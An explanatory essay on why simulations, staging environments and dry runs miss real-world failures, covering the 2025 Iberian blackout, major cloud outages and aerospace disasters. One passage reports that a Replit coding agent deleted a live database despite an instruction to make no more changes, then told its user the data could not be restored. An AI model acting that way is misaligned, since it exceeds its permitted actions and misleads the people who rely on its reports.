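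A correct model can also become wrong without any physical change to the grid. NERC warns that updating an inverter's built-in software can reset its controls to factory values. The plant then responds to the next disturbance differently than studies predict, because they still use the old settings.

In May 2025 NERC issued a Level 3 alert urging planners to check models against field performance and owners to keep the models matched to the installed equipment. Companies had to respond to the alert but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. NERC also asked transmission companies and planners when they would make the improvements, and allowed them to answer "No Plans to Update".

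FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) then made rules binding. Planners must compare their steady-state and dynamic simulations with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. Owners must also show that their models represent the equipment in service. The order exempts owners of some older plants from supplying a detailed model of electromagnetic transients if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Six regional grid operators objected that planners could not assess their systems accurately without these models. NERC answered that building the models would require owners to stress their plants deliberately, which could endanger the grid, and FERC agreed. Planners can use a generic model of that type of plant instead.

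### Speed and scope: Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity supply, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), which summarises the first official report, says that planning studies had found the grid secure. Europe's regional coordination centres had detected no violations of the N-1 rule and no conflicts between planned outages, and had expected enough generation to meet demand. The final inquiry does not support the article's inference that the blackout came from rapid cascading failures "rather than pre-existing grid deficiencies".

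The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a combination of weaknesses in voltage control. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid oscillated twice. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume. Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Staff switched these coils by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected.

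Most Spanish renewable plants made the problem worse because the rules required them to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At the highest ratio used, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power for each MW of output. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW just after 12:32. That could have reduced absorption by up to about 100 Mvar just as the grid needed more.

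At 12:32:57 high voltage tripped a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that had also been absorbing reactive power. Voltage rose further, and another 727 MW tripped at 12:33:16, followed a second later by 928 MW. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. The emergency schemes worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation. They respond by disconnecting customers, which does not correct excessive voltage and may raise it further.

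A planning study that assumes plants obey the rules can miss this sequence, because in its model the first loss need not cause the second. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says that its calculations that day, as on any other, assumed that all generators met their technical obligations, but that conventional plants failed to absorb the reactive power required of them. The expert panel found that several large generators had absorbed less than required, and that some plants had protection set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

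Small rooftop solar systems added to the cascade, and operators could not see or control most of them. Modelling these systems takes unusual effort. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes how Sri Lanka's grid owner went door to door to collect logs from thousands of inverters after a national blackout in February 2025.

The checks also barely covered how fast voltage could change. The official European scale for grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. According to the part of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds before collapsing. The scale is meant for classifying incidents, not planning, but a preview with a similar time threshold would have recorded no voltage violation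 until the blackout.

EPRI, an American research institute, also notes that contingency software typically runs every five or ten minutes, so an operator acting quickly may take several steps before seeing the forecast effect of the first. Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the direct-current link to France. The grid also no longer matched the plan made the day before. One of two generators assigned to control voltage in the south-west had become unavailable overnight, and Red Eléctrica had not scheduled a replacement.

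Iberdrola and Endesa, which sponsored EPRI's review, own power plants in Spain, so they have an interest in findings that draw attention to the operator's decisions, just as Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants. Official records confirm the switching actions. It is less certain that these happened too fast for the software to keep up, because, as EPRI acknowledges, no public report documents which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. The expert panel is the better guide to the causes because its leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. Its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia from rotating generators would not have kept Iberia connected to the rest of Europe.

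The panel recommended that renewable plants regulate voltage actively, that reactors switch automatically, that grid operators check plants' protection settings and that Spain adopt the narrower voltage range used elsewhere in Europe. These recommendations are voluntary. In June 2025, Spain's regulator had already approved a procedure that lets renewable plants regulate voltage.

### The failures that did not happen

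These cases cannot show how often grid models are wrong, because inquiries study only failures. When contingency analysis shows that losing one line would overload a neighbouring line, an operator adjusts a generator, and if the first line later trips, customers notice nothing. Such a success doesn't lead to an inquiry report like the 472-page one on the Iberian blackout.

FERC's order counts 170 registered transmission operators and 12 registered reliability coordinators. If each makes one assessment every half hour, together they make more than three million a year. On most of those occasions nothing would have failed anyway, so the total doesn't show how many blackouts the assessments prevented. To estimate the tools' value fairly, we would need to know how often they found a real danger, how often operators acted on it, and how often the component in question then failed. Ohio in 2003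 gives some idea of what can happen to a grid without these tools, though failed alarms and untrimmed trees also contributed to that blackout.

Small disturbances are a better source of evidence than blackouts or uneventful days, because they test the model while the damage is limited. The Iberian panel wants operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip, even in normal operation. Spain could have learned from a small disturbance six days before the blackout. On the evening of 22 April, voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes, passing 435 kV, and protection disconnected some of the companies connected to the grid. Two days later, the voltage fell just as quickly. EPRI found no comprehensive published report on either event.

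## Why do software changes that pass in a test copy still cause outages?

Unlike Brazil's grid operator, which had to trust other companies' models of their wind and solar plants, a software team can copy its own program exactly and run the copy. But it can't so easily copy the conditions in which the program is used. A test copy usually differs from the live service in its data, configuration, scale, traffic, permissions, timing, accumulated state and connections to outside services. Each of these differences has contributed to a large outage in recent years. Many of the changes responsible looked minor. Cisco ThousandEyes, which monitors networks, found that changes to background configuration were a frequent cause of the biggest outages of 2025, according to a summary by Dubie in Network World.

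### What each kind of preview runs

| Preview | What actually runs | What it predicts or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computed list of changes (Terraform plan) | Queries about what exists now | Whether the cloud provider will accept the changes, and their effects |
| Server-side dry run (Kubernetes) | The live control server's permission and validity checks | Whether the new program starts and works |
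| Staging environment | The new program, on a copy of the service | Real data, users and outside services |
| Traffic replay | The new program, on recorded requests | How users would react to different responses |
| Network model (Batfish) | Only the model, which computes routes from configuration files | Router behaviour that the model's developers did not include |

Terraform is a tool for describing servers, databases and networks in text files. Its `plan` command compares the files with what already exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The list can show that a one-word edit would destroy a database and build a new one, because the cloud provider cannot change that setting in place. However, `plan` creates nothing, so a plan that looks fine can still fail halfway through when it is carried out because the account has reached its quota.

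Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, can test a proposed change with a server-side dry run. The live control server puts the change through the same checks as a real one and stops before saving it. Passing is good evidence that Kubernetes would accept the change. But the dry run doesn't start any programs, so a change can pass even if its program would crash on startup.

A staging environment is a copy of a software service where engineers try changes before users see them. It actually runs the new program, but usually on invented or simplified data. Engineers can make the input more realistic by replaying recorded traffic, but the recording is a fixed list of requests. If the new version returns an error, a real customer may press the button three more times, and the replay won't include those extra requests.

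Batfish simulates computer networks. It reads the routers' configuration files, works out where they would send traffic, and can search every possible packet for one that breaks a rule, such as reaching a private server from the internet, which no test with real traffic could do. Its results still depend on how well its developers understood each manufacturer's routers. Microsoft's CrystalNet instead runs the manufacturers' own router software on virtual machines, so testing can also reveal bugs in that software.

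### Data that nobody tried

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a file of patterns for CrowdStrike's software to match against activity on each machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that patterns of this type had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The missing value did no harm as long as the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything. The new file required a specific match in that field, so the software read past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows.

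All twelve automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. The first updates of this type sent to customers did too, so their success was no evidence that the field worked. CrowdStrike had also run a stress test with the real software on various operating systems and workloads. The same tests would have passed on a more faithful copy, but one test with an ordinary pattern instead of a wildcard in the last field would have crashed a test machine.

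That test could have been found systematically. If each of the 21 fields can hold either a wildcard or a real pattern, there are about two million combinations, but trying a real pattern in each field once takes only 21 tests. CrowdStrike now does this for every type of update. It also tests each new file. Previously, it tested one example of each type and relied on a validator to check later files. The validator was designed on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values.

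Google's outage on 12 June 2025 resulted from two changes made two weeks apart, according to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within quota. The new code went out region by region without trouble because no policy used it yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed worldwide because the new code could not handle the blank fields.

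Google says that if it had put the feature behind a switch and turned it on gradually, "the issue would have been caught in staging". That would be true only if staging had also contained a policy with blank fields. Without one, the feature would have run there without failing, as it did in the regional rollout.

Even staging data that closely resembles live data can lack the case that triggers a failure. On 20 February 2026 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, released a task to remove blocks of customers' internet addresses that were awaiting deletion. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task's query included the `pending_delete` filter but gave it no value. The server treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block. The task began deleting them and took about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks off the internet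 before an engineer stopped it fifty minutes later. The incident lasted just over six hours.

Cloudflare says its staging data matched production as closely as possible, but its mock data was inadequate for this case. Its engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the task acting on its own. A mock database in which every block is awaiting deletion, for example, would hide the bug, because deleting everything would be the right result. A dry run on the live data would have listed all 4,306 blocks. Even if nobody had read the list, a limit on how many blocks one task may delete would have stopped the task. Cloudflare plans to add a safeguard of this kind.

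### Permissions, and harm in a different system

Cloudflare's larger outage, on 18 November 2025, began with a permissions change that did what it was supposed to do. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how engineers let database users see the details of some underlying tables. An existing query listed the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant, so it now found the same columns again in the underlying tables. Cloudflare used the result to build a file of traits for recognising bots. The program that handles customers' traffic normally used about 60 traits and allowed up to 200. The enlarged file exceeded the limit, and the program crashed. (Prince describes the file as having doubled, but going from 60 to more than 200 would take more than a threefold increase.)

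A test of the database alone would have passed, because the new query results were accurate. Engineers would have had to run the query, build the file and load it into the traffic program to see the harm. Even one full run might have missed it, because only part of the database cluster had the new permissions at first. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and which machine ran the query determined whether the file was good or bad. The service therefore kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

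A much simpler test would have been to give the traffic program a file with 201 traits. But a test that looked only for error messages would have passed an older version of the program, which didn't crash on the bad file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked bots also blocked people.

### Timing and accumulated state

Some faults need a sequence of events that testers are unlikely to produce. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one such fault, which caused an outage on 19 October 2025. Programs find DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS updates DynamoDB's entries automatically. One component writes plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of a second component, called Enactors, apply those plans.

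Each Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, but only once, before it starts. That evening one Enactor ran so late that its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, where it replaced a new plan with a very old one. Another Enactor was clearing out very old plans at the time and deleted the one just put in force. This left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB, and the automatic system could not repair itself. Zheng and colleagues studied the same weakness in experiments where an early check let through as many unsafe writes as no check.

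In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard said that a unit test, which exercises one small piece of code, might run a million times without producing this sequence. If the sequence occurred once in ten million updates, a million test runs would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing it, but a live service making a million updates a day would encounter it about every ten days. A freshly built test copy may never produce it, because it contains no old plans to clear out.

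To find faults like this, engineers can build a formal model, a mathematical description of a system, and have a program explore every state the model can reach. AWS had no formal model of its directory system, so its engineers built one after the outage with help from the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q. According to Howard, the original design was correct, but the code had gradually departed from it in small ways. A formal model from the start would therefore not necessarily have prevented the outage. Amazon Q was more useful in comparing the model with the live code, where it found the differences that led to the fault. It also flagged differences that existed only because the model was simplified, and the engineers had to separate these from the real faults.

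### Scale, traffic and outside services

AWS restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but customers' ability to start new virtual servers took another eleven hours to recover fully. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers has to hold a "lease" on each one, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When the system tried to renew them all, there were so many that requests timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, but engineers eventually got the system working by limiting new requests and restarting parts of it.

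A small test copy can miss such a collapse. For example, a manager that can renew 100 leases a second would recover in ten seconds in a test with 1,000 servers. With 100,000 servers, the queue would take almost 17 minutes to clear. If requests expire after a minute, most would expire before their turn and go back to the end of the queue. AWS already tested at scale and is now adding tests of this recovery process.

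Traffic caused a similar problem for Google in June 2025. When Service Control restarted in one of the larger regions, its many copies read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had a fix in place worldwide within 40 minutes, but that region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

The same outage disrupted companies that had changed nothing themselves. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify, Mailchimp and Cloudflare among them. Test copies often replace outside services with stand-ins that always respond. Testing in such a copy cannot show what happens when an outside service fails unless someone deliberately makes the stand-in fail.

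### Unusual configurations and faulty safeguards

Facebook had a program that audited maintenance commands before they ran, but by the company's account, a bug stopped it from blocking a harmful command on 4 October 2021. An engineer doing routine work had issued the command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network linking Facebook's data centres, and it disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook's directory servers then withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do if they lost contact with the data centres. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours.

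Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM anything more about the command, the audit program or the bug, so it is hard to draw a precise lesson. The program may have simulated the command's effects or simply compared the command with a list of rules. Facebook also ran "storm" drills, in which it took a data centre or an entire region offline on purpose. According to the company's account, reposted by gengwg (2021) in *more details about october 4 outage*, these drills helped engineers restore services without causing a second failure. However, they had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

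Turning off a safeguard can also be risky. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was releasing a security fix that caused errors in an internal testing tool, so engineers disabled the tool across the whole network. Disabling it triggered a fault in the live service. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

Maintenance can put a system into a configuration that its designers overlooked. A Google data centre in the London region lost power on 20 October 2026 because of an error much like the stuck breaker signal in the three-bus grid. Google Cloud (2026) explains that workers had opened the breaker on one of the site's two main power feeds for repairs. When the other feed failed, a control program should have started the generators. But its sensor was on the supply side of the open breaker, where there was still voltage,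 so the program treated the site as having power. The backup controller ran the same logic and made the same error. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the disruption lasted just over six hours. A test in the normal configuration could easily miss this flaw, because when both breakers are closed, voltage at the sensor does mean that power is available.

### How many failures could a simple test have caught?

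*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Ding Yuan and colleagues, 2014) traced the causes of 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had correctly detected a minor error and then handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of them. Reproducing the failures rarely required a large test copy, since three machines were enough for 98% of all 198 and a unit test was enough for 77%.

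These figures are a strong argument for testing how software responds to bad inputs and errors before paying for a more realistic copy. They probably overstate what testers would have found in practice, because a test is far easier to write once the failure has happened. The study also covered individual open-source systems, where a collapse like the one at AWS, which involved several services at very large scale, is less likely to occur.

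*What Bugs Cause Production Cloud Incidents?* (Haopeng Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined 112 serious incidents that software bugs caused in Microsoft's Azure cloud over about six months. Roughly a fifth arose because different components made conflicting assumptions about data, as CrowdStrike's did about the number of fields. Timing accounted for about an eighth. All these bugs had got past testing. But like the blackout inquiries, both studies cover only failures, so they cannot show what share of all bugs testing misses.

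Since nobody can list every bad input in advance, software also needs a safe way to fail. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* attributes the company's November and December 2025 outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. Where possible, Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last working configuration when they cannot read a new one. The company also releases most configuration changes gradually while monitoring their effects, and uses AI reviewers to check new code against its engineering rules. Falling back to an old configuration would have prevented the November crash. In February 2026, however, a clean-up task in Cloudflare's programme to make changes safer caused deletions that the fallback would not have prevented, because the server accepted the task's faulty request as valid.

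### AI agents with access to live systems

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

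The agent had been developing the app on the live app's database, so it had no separate copy in which it could make mistakes safely. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases. He also promised staging environments and a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them.

Separating the development database from the live one is more reliable than giving the agent an instruction, which it may not follow. Separation works only if the agent can't reach the live system's credentials, and in the Railway deletion it could. Even then, the developer must eventually apply the finished changes to the live database, where a command that takes a second on a nearly empty development table may lock a table of ten million customers for several minutes.

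Agents may also have to repair a live system after a cyberattack. Responders isolate servers, remove the attacker's access and restore services, and a mistaken command can make the damage worse. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses a digital twin to try recovery actions first. The twin simulates how the attack could spread between servers, which helps a planner decide which server to recover next. A small language model then proposes commands for that server, and the twin runs them on a replica. The planner rejects any command that fails to run and chooses, from the rest, the one with the shortest expected recovery time. The language model uses the result to plan the next step.

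Gao and colleagues staged three attacks on a five-server network and ran each method 50 times. Their system fully recovered the network in about 90% of runs, while four larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, stayed below 75%. Part of this advantage may come from their small model's special training on security incidents rather than from the twin. LLM-IR, an earlier agent, is a closer comparison because it also looks several steps ahead but doesn't try its commands in a twin. It and another earlier agent recovered the network in 50% to 65% of runs.

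The final scores came from the same twin in which the system had tried its commands, so a command that worked in the trial was very likely to work again during scoring. The experiment therefore does not measure how well the method would work on a live network. The reported recovery times also leave out the time spent planning and testing in the twin. During a real attack, the intruder could use that time to reach another server, and the twin would then be out of date.

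## Which engineering disasters had been simulated beforehand, and what did the simulation leave out?

Rocket launches and similar operations can't be undone, so engineers simulate them at length beforehand. When one fails anyway, investigators examine the simulations too. In six well-documented failures between 1991 and 2023, a simulation or calculation had supported going ahead, and investigators later identified what it had left out.

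### Conditions that nobody ran

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The fault was in its two inertial units, which measure the rocket's motion and orientation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that they were practically the same as the units on Ariane 4. They still ran a routine that aligned the units on the launch pad and continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had allowed Ariane 4 to restart its countdown quickly after a late pause. The routine had no use on Ariane 5, but engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change working software.

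A routine in Ariane 5's navigation software computed a number related to horizontal velocity and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large to store. The backup navigation unit shut down, and the active unit, which ran the same software, shut down a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

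Engineers had simulated the complete flight many times, including unusual atmospheric conditions and equipment failures, but they used software in place of the real inertial units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they were regarded as already qualified and the test electronics could not feed them precise enough signals. Failures were also hard to simulate with real hardware, and the units ran on a faster cycle than the simulation. The board considered these arguments technically valid but thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better.

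The flight simulation relied on the units' own qualification tests, but these didn't cover the new flight either, because the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. Engineers could have tested a unit on the ground by putting it on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the planned trajectory. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

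ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound. According to *ExoMars 2016*, the shortened report of the official inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the capsule briefly swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a "saturation" flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if the capsule were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

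The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly, and the software converted this range, $r$, into an altitude using the estimated tilt, $\theta$:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

The cosine of 165° is about −0.97, so a range of 4 km would become an altitude of −3.9 km. Because the calculated altitude was below the ground, the software released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds and shut them off at an altitude of 3.7 km.

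Before the flight, engineers had repeatedly simulated the whole descent under randomly varied conditions, a standard method that NASA also uses. Their parachute model left out the rapid changes in canopy area that occur at supersonic speeds. The inquiry found that these changes alone could explain the violent swinging. Some simplification was unavoidable because a parachute opening at that speed is very hard to model. But the simulations had shown that rotation above 150 degrees per second was possible, and nobody studied what would happen if several bad conditions combined to make the rotation worse.

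The team also wrongly believed that the sensor's saturation flag lasted only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a flag that short would turn the estimated orientation by about 2 degrees, whereas one lasting a full second would turn it by 150. Nobody measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor or tested the sensor at saturation after delivery. Spinning it past its limit and timing the flag would have been far easier than modelling the parachute. A high-altitude drop test, which the project had cancelled, would not have revealed the swinging because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

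### A model used outside its tested range

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A block of insulating foam had struck the left wing 82 seconds after launch, so engineers had about two weeks to decide whether the shuttle could return safely. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes how they turned to Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

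$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth, and $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the projectile's length, diameter and density. $V$ is its speed at right angles to the surface, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had checked the formula against tests with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches. They estimated the foam block at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. Its density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were within the formula's accepted ranges, but its diameter was 6 inches, above the limit of 2 inches.

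Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's stronger lower layer. Both points were true, but neither showed that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a block 400 times larger than those pieces.

The fatal damage was to a panel of reinforced carbon on the wing's front edge, not to the tiles. For these panels, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with small pieces of ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the one scenario in which debris hit a panel had an angle of 21 degrees. But because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would survive. They did not analyze it further, partly because of a long-standing belief that foam could not harm these panels.

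NASA could have fired foam at a panel in any of the years before the flight, though probably not while Columbia was in orbit. Today reported that a member of the board had found no record of NASA ever doing so. When investigators ran the test on 7 July 2003, a 0.76 kg piece of foam punched a hole about 40 cm square, according to Warwick. A single shot might still have understated the danger, since in an earlier one only a corner of the foam hit the panel, which cracked but was not punctured.

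More detailed physics programs already existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them for predicting debris damage to the shuttle because checking them against tests took time. Engineers did that checking after the Columbia accident. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* describes how they compared results from one such program, LS-DYNA, with a full-scale panel test before using it to predict damage from foam, ice and other debris.

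### A numerical error

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord on 23 August 1991 while its builders were lowering it to prepare for fitting the deck. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. At a depth of about 65 m, the wall gave way at a tricell, a triangular joint where cells meet.

The equations for the Sleipner structure were correct, unlike the models in the Brazilian blackout, but the computer solved them inaccurately. The engineers had used the finite-element method, which divides a structure into small pieces, 23,000 in this case, and calculates the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports that the shear forces, which push one part of a wall sideways past the next, came out at only 53% of their correct values in the area that failed.

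A simplified wall illustrates how this can happen. Under even water pressure, the shear rises steadily from zero in the middle of the wall to a maximum at each end. If the program reports one average value for each piece, and $n$ equal pieces cover each half of the wall, the value for the end piece is this fraction of the true maximum:

$$1-\frac{1}{2n}$$

One piece gives 50%, two give 75% and five give 90%. The real analysis was more complicated, but it can be checked the same way, by repeating the calculation with smaller pieces and seeing whether the answer changes. Its accuracy depends on how many of the 23,000 pieces are at the joint where the forces change fastest, rather than on the total.

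Simple arithmetic would also have helped. *NBC Number 06* (Ramsay Maunder Associates, 2016), an exercise based on the Sleipner errors, notes that an engineer can often predict where such forces peak and, in the tricell's case, how large they are. At a depth of 65 m, seawater presses on each square metre of wall with roughly 65 tonnes. A strip of wall 1 m high and 4 m wide must therefore hold back 260 tonnes, or 130 at each end. If an analysis gives only 53% of that, it leaves about 120 tonnes of the load unsupported.

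Besides using the low shear figure, the designers did not design the joint separately, and they detailed its steel reinforcement badly. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, making some of the steel bars about half a metre longer would have let the tricell withstand about 20 m more water.

The builder later tested eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). A more careful computer analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 m, close to the actual depth. Either the tests or the analysis could have exposed the weakness if done before the builders lowered the platform.

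### Parts tested separately

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew on 20 December 2019, without a crew, and failed to reach the International Space Station. Its clock was wrong by 11 hours because the software had taken the time from the rocket too early in the countdown, so the capsule skipped the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit. Controllers ordered the burn, but by then the capsule had used too much fuel to dock.

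Boeing had simulated Starliner's launch with United Launch Alliance, the rocket's maker, but ended the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. The burn was due about half an hour after lift-off. John Mulholland, the programme's manager, said in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that running the test "for a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the clock error. The team had split the mission into segments because a run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours, and had not realised how much depended on the clock. A test that begins in orbit starts with whatever time the testers enter, so it cannot show that the launch would leave the clock wrong.

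A second error was more dangerous. The service module, which carries the main thrusters, separates from the crew module before re-entry. The service module's controller needed one thruster map for the joined spacecraft and another for after separation, but it had only the first. As a result, the service module could have hit the crew module and damaged its heat shield. Testers did not catch the error because the real controller was at a thruster test in New Mexico, and the software used in its place also lacked the correct map.

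The failed burn led engineers to review the rest of the mission while Starliner was still in orbit. The real controller, which had been missing from the simulation before launch, was back in the laboratory by then, so they reran the separation sequence with it and found the error the earlier simulation had missed. They sent the capsule a correction about three hours before landing, according to SpaceNews.

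ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) lists 21 recommendations on testing and simulation, including a complete test run, with as much real hardware as possible, before every flight. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Software Milestone Achieved by Starliner Team* reports that Boeing's rehearsal for the next uncrewed flight lasted more than 100 hours. Starliner docked on that flight on 21 May 2022.

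Before Starliner's first crewed flight in June 2024, Boeing rehearsed the mission by running the flight software from end to end in a laboratory. The rehearsal couldn't show how the thrusters would perform in space. Propulsion problems in orbit extended the capsule's planned stay of 8 to 14 days to 93, and NASA brought it back without its crew.

### A simulation not repeated after a change

On 26 April 2023 a lander built by the Japanese company ispace slowed almost to a stop about 5 km above the Moon because its software had calculated that it was at the surface. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell. ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped. This reading was correct, but it differed so much from the software's own estimate that the software classified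 the sensor as faulty and stopped using its data. A power grid's state estimator can likewise discard accurate meter readings when the recorded map of the network is wrong.

ispace had run numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain on the final route. The original target was a plain with few craters. ispace changed the site after the critical design review, in which engineers approve the detailed design. SpaceNews quotes its technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, as saying the company did so to increase the mission's benefit to itself and its customers. According to Mehta in *Moon Monday #129*, ispace settled on the final site, a crater, only a month before the December 2022 launch.

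Flying the new route in the existing simulator was feasible, even after launch. A few weeks is a short time to repeat a test campaign, but the lander took more than four months to reach its landing attempt, and the simulations already used real terrain data. A simulation of the new route would have included the 3 km drop.

The filter had a sensible purpose, to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. Ariane 5 and Schiaparelli had similar safeguards. Ariane's designers made a unit shut down after any software error because they expected random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. Schiaparelli's software detected that its radar and its orientation estimate disagreed, but its designers had considered only that the radar might be wrong. In all three cases the hardware worked, but the software relied on a false assumption. Simulating hardware faults would not have revealed this, because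 the safeguards could handle them.

### Hindsight and the missions that succeeded

Like the blackouts, these six failures cannot show how often simulations miss a harm. Every simulation leaves something out, usually without consequence. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected number, but it never caused a failure because the rocket's trajectory kept the number small. The Ariane board noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems, none of which leads to a public inquiry. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully, and the faults in its parachute model would probably never have come to light.

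Some of the missing tests are obvious only in hindsight. Engineers would have thought to fire foam at a wing panel only if they suspected that foam was dangerous, and to time the saturation flag only if they expected saturation. The tests that would have exposed the other four faults required no such suspicion. Ariane's engineers needed to run the real inertial unit through the planned flight, Boeing needed to test the whole mission, ispace needed to simulate the final route, and Sleipner's designers needed to repeat a calculation with a finer mesh. These four cases are therefore better evidence that the engineers could have done more with what they knew at the time.

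Simulation has also supported first attempts that worked. In August 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering rocket stage, which nobody had done before. Engineers could not rehearse the full descent on Earth, where gravity is stronger and the air is much thicker, so they relied heavily on the same kind of randomised simulation that ESA later used for Schiaparelli.

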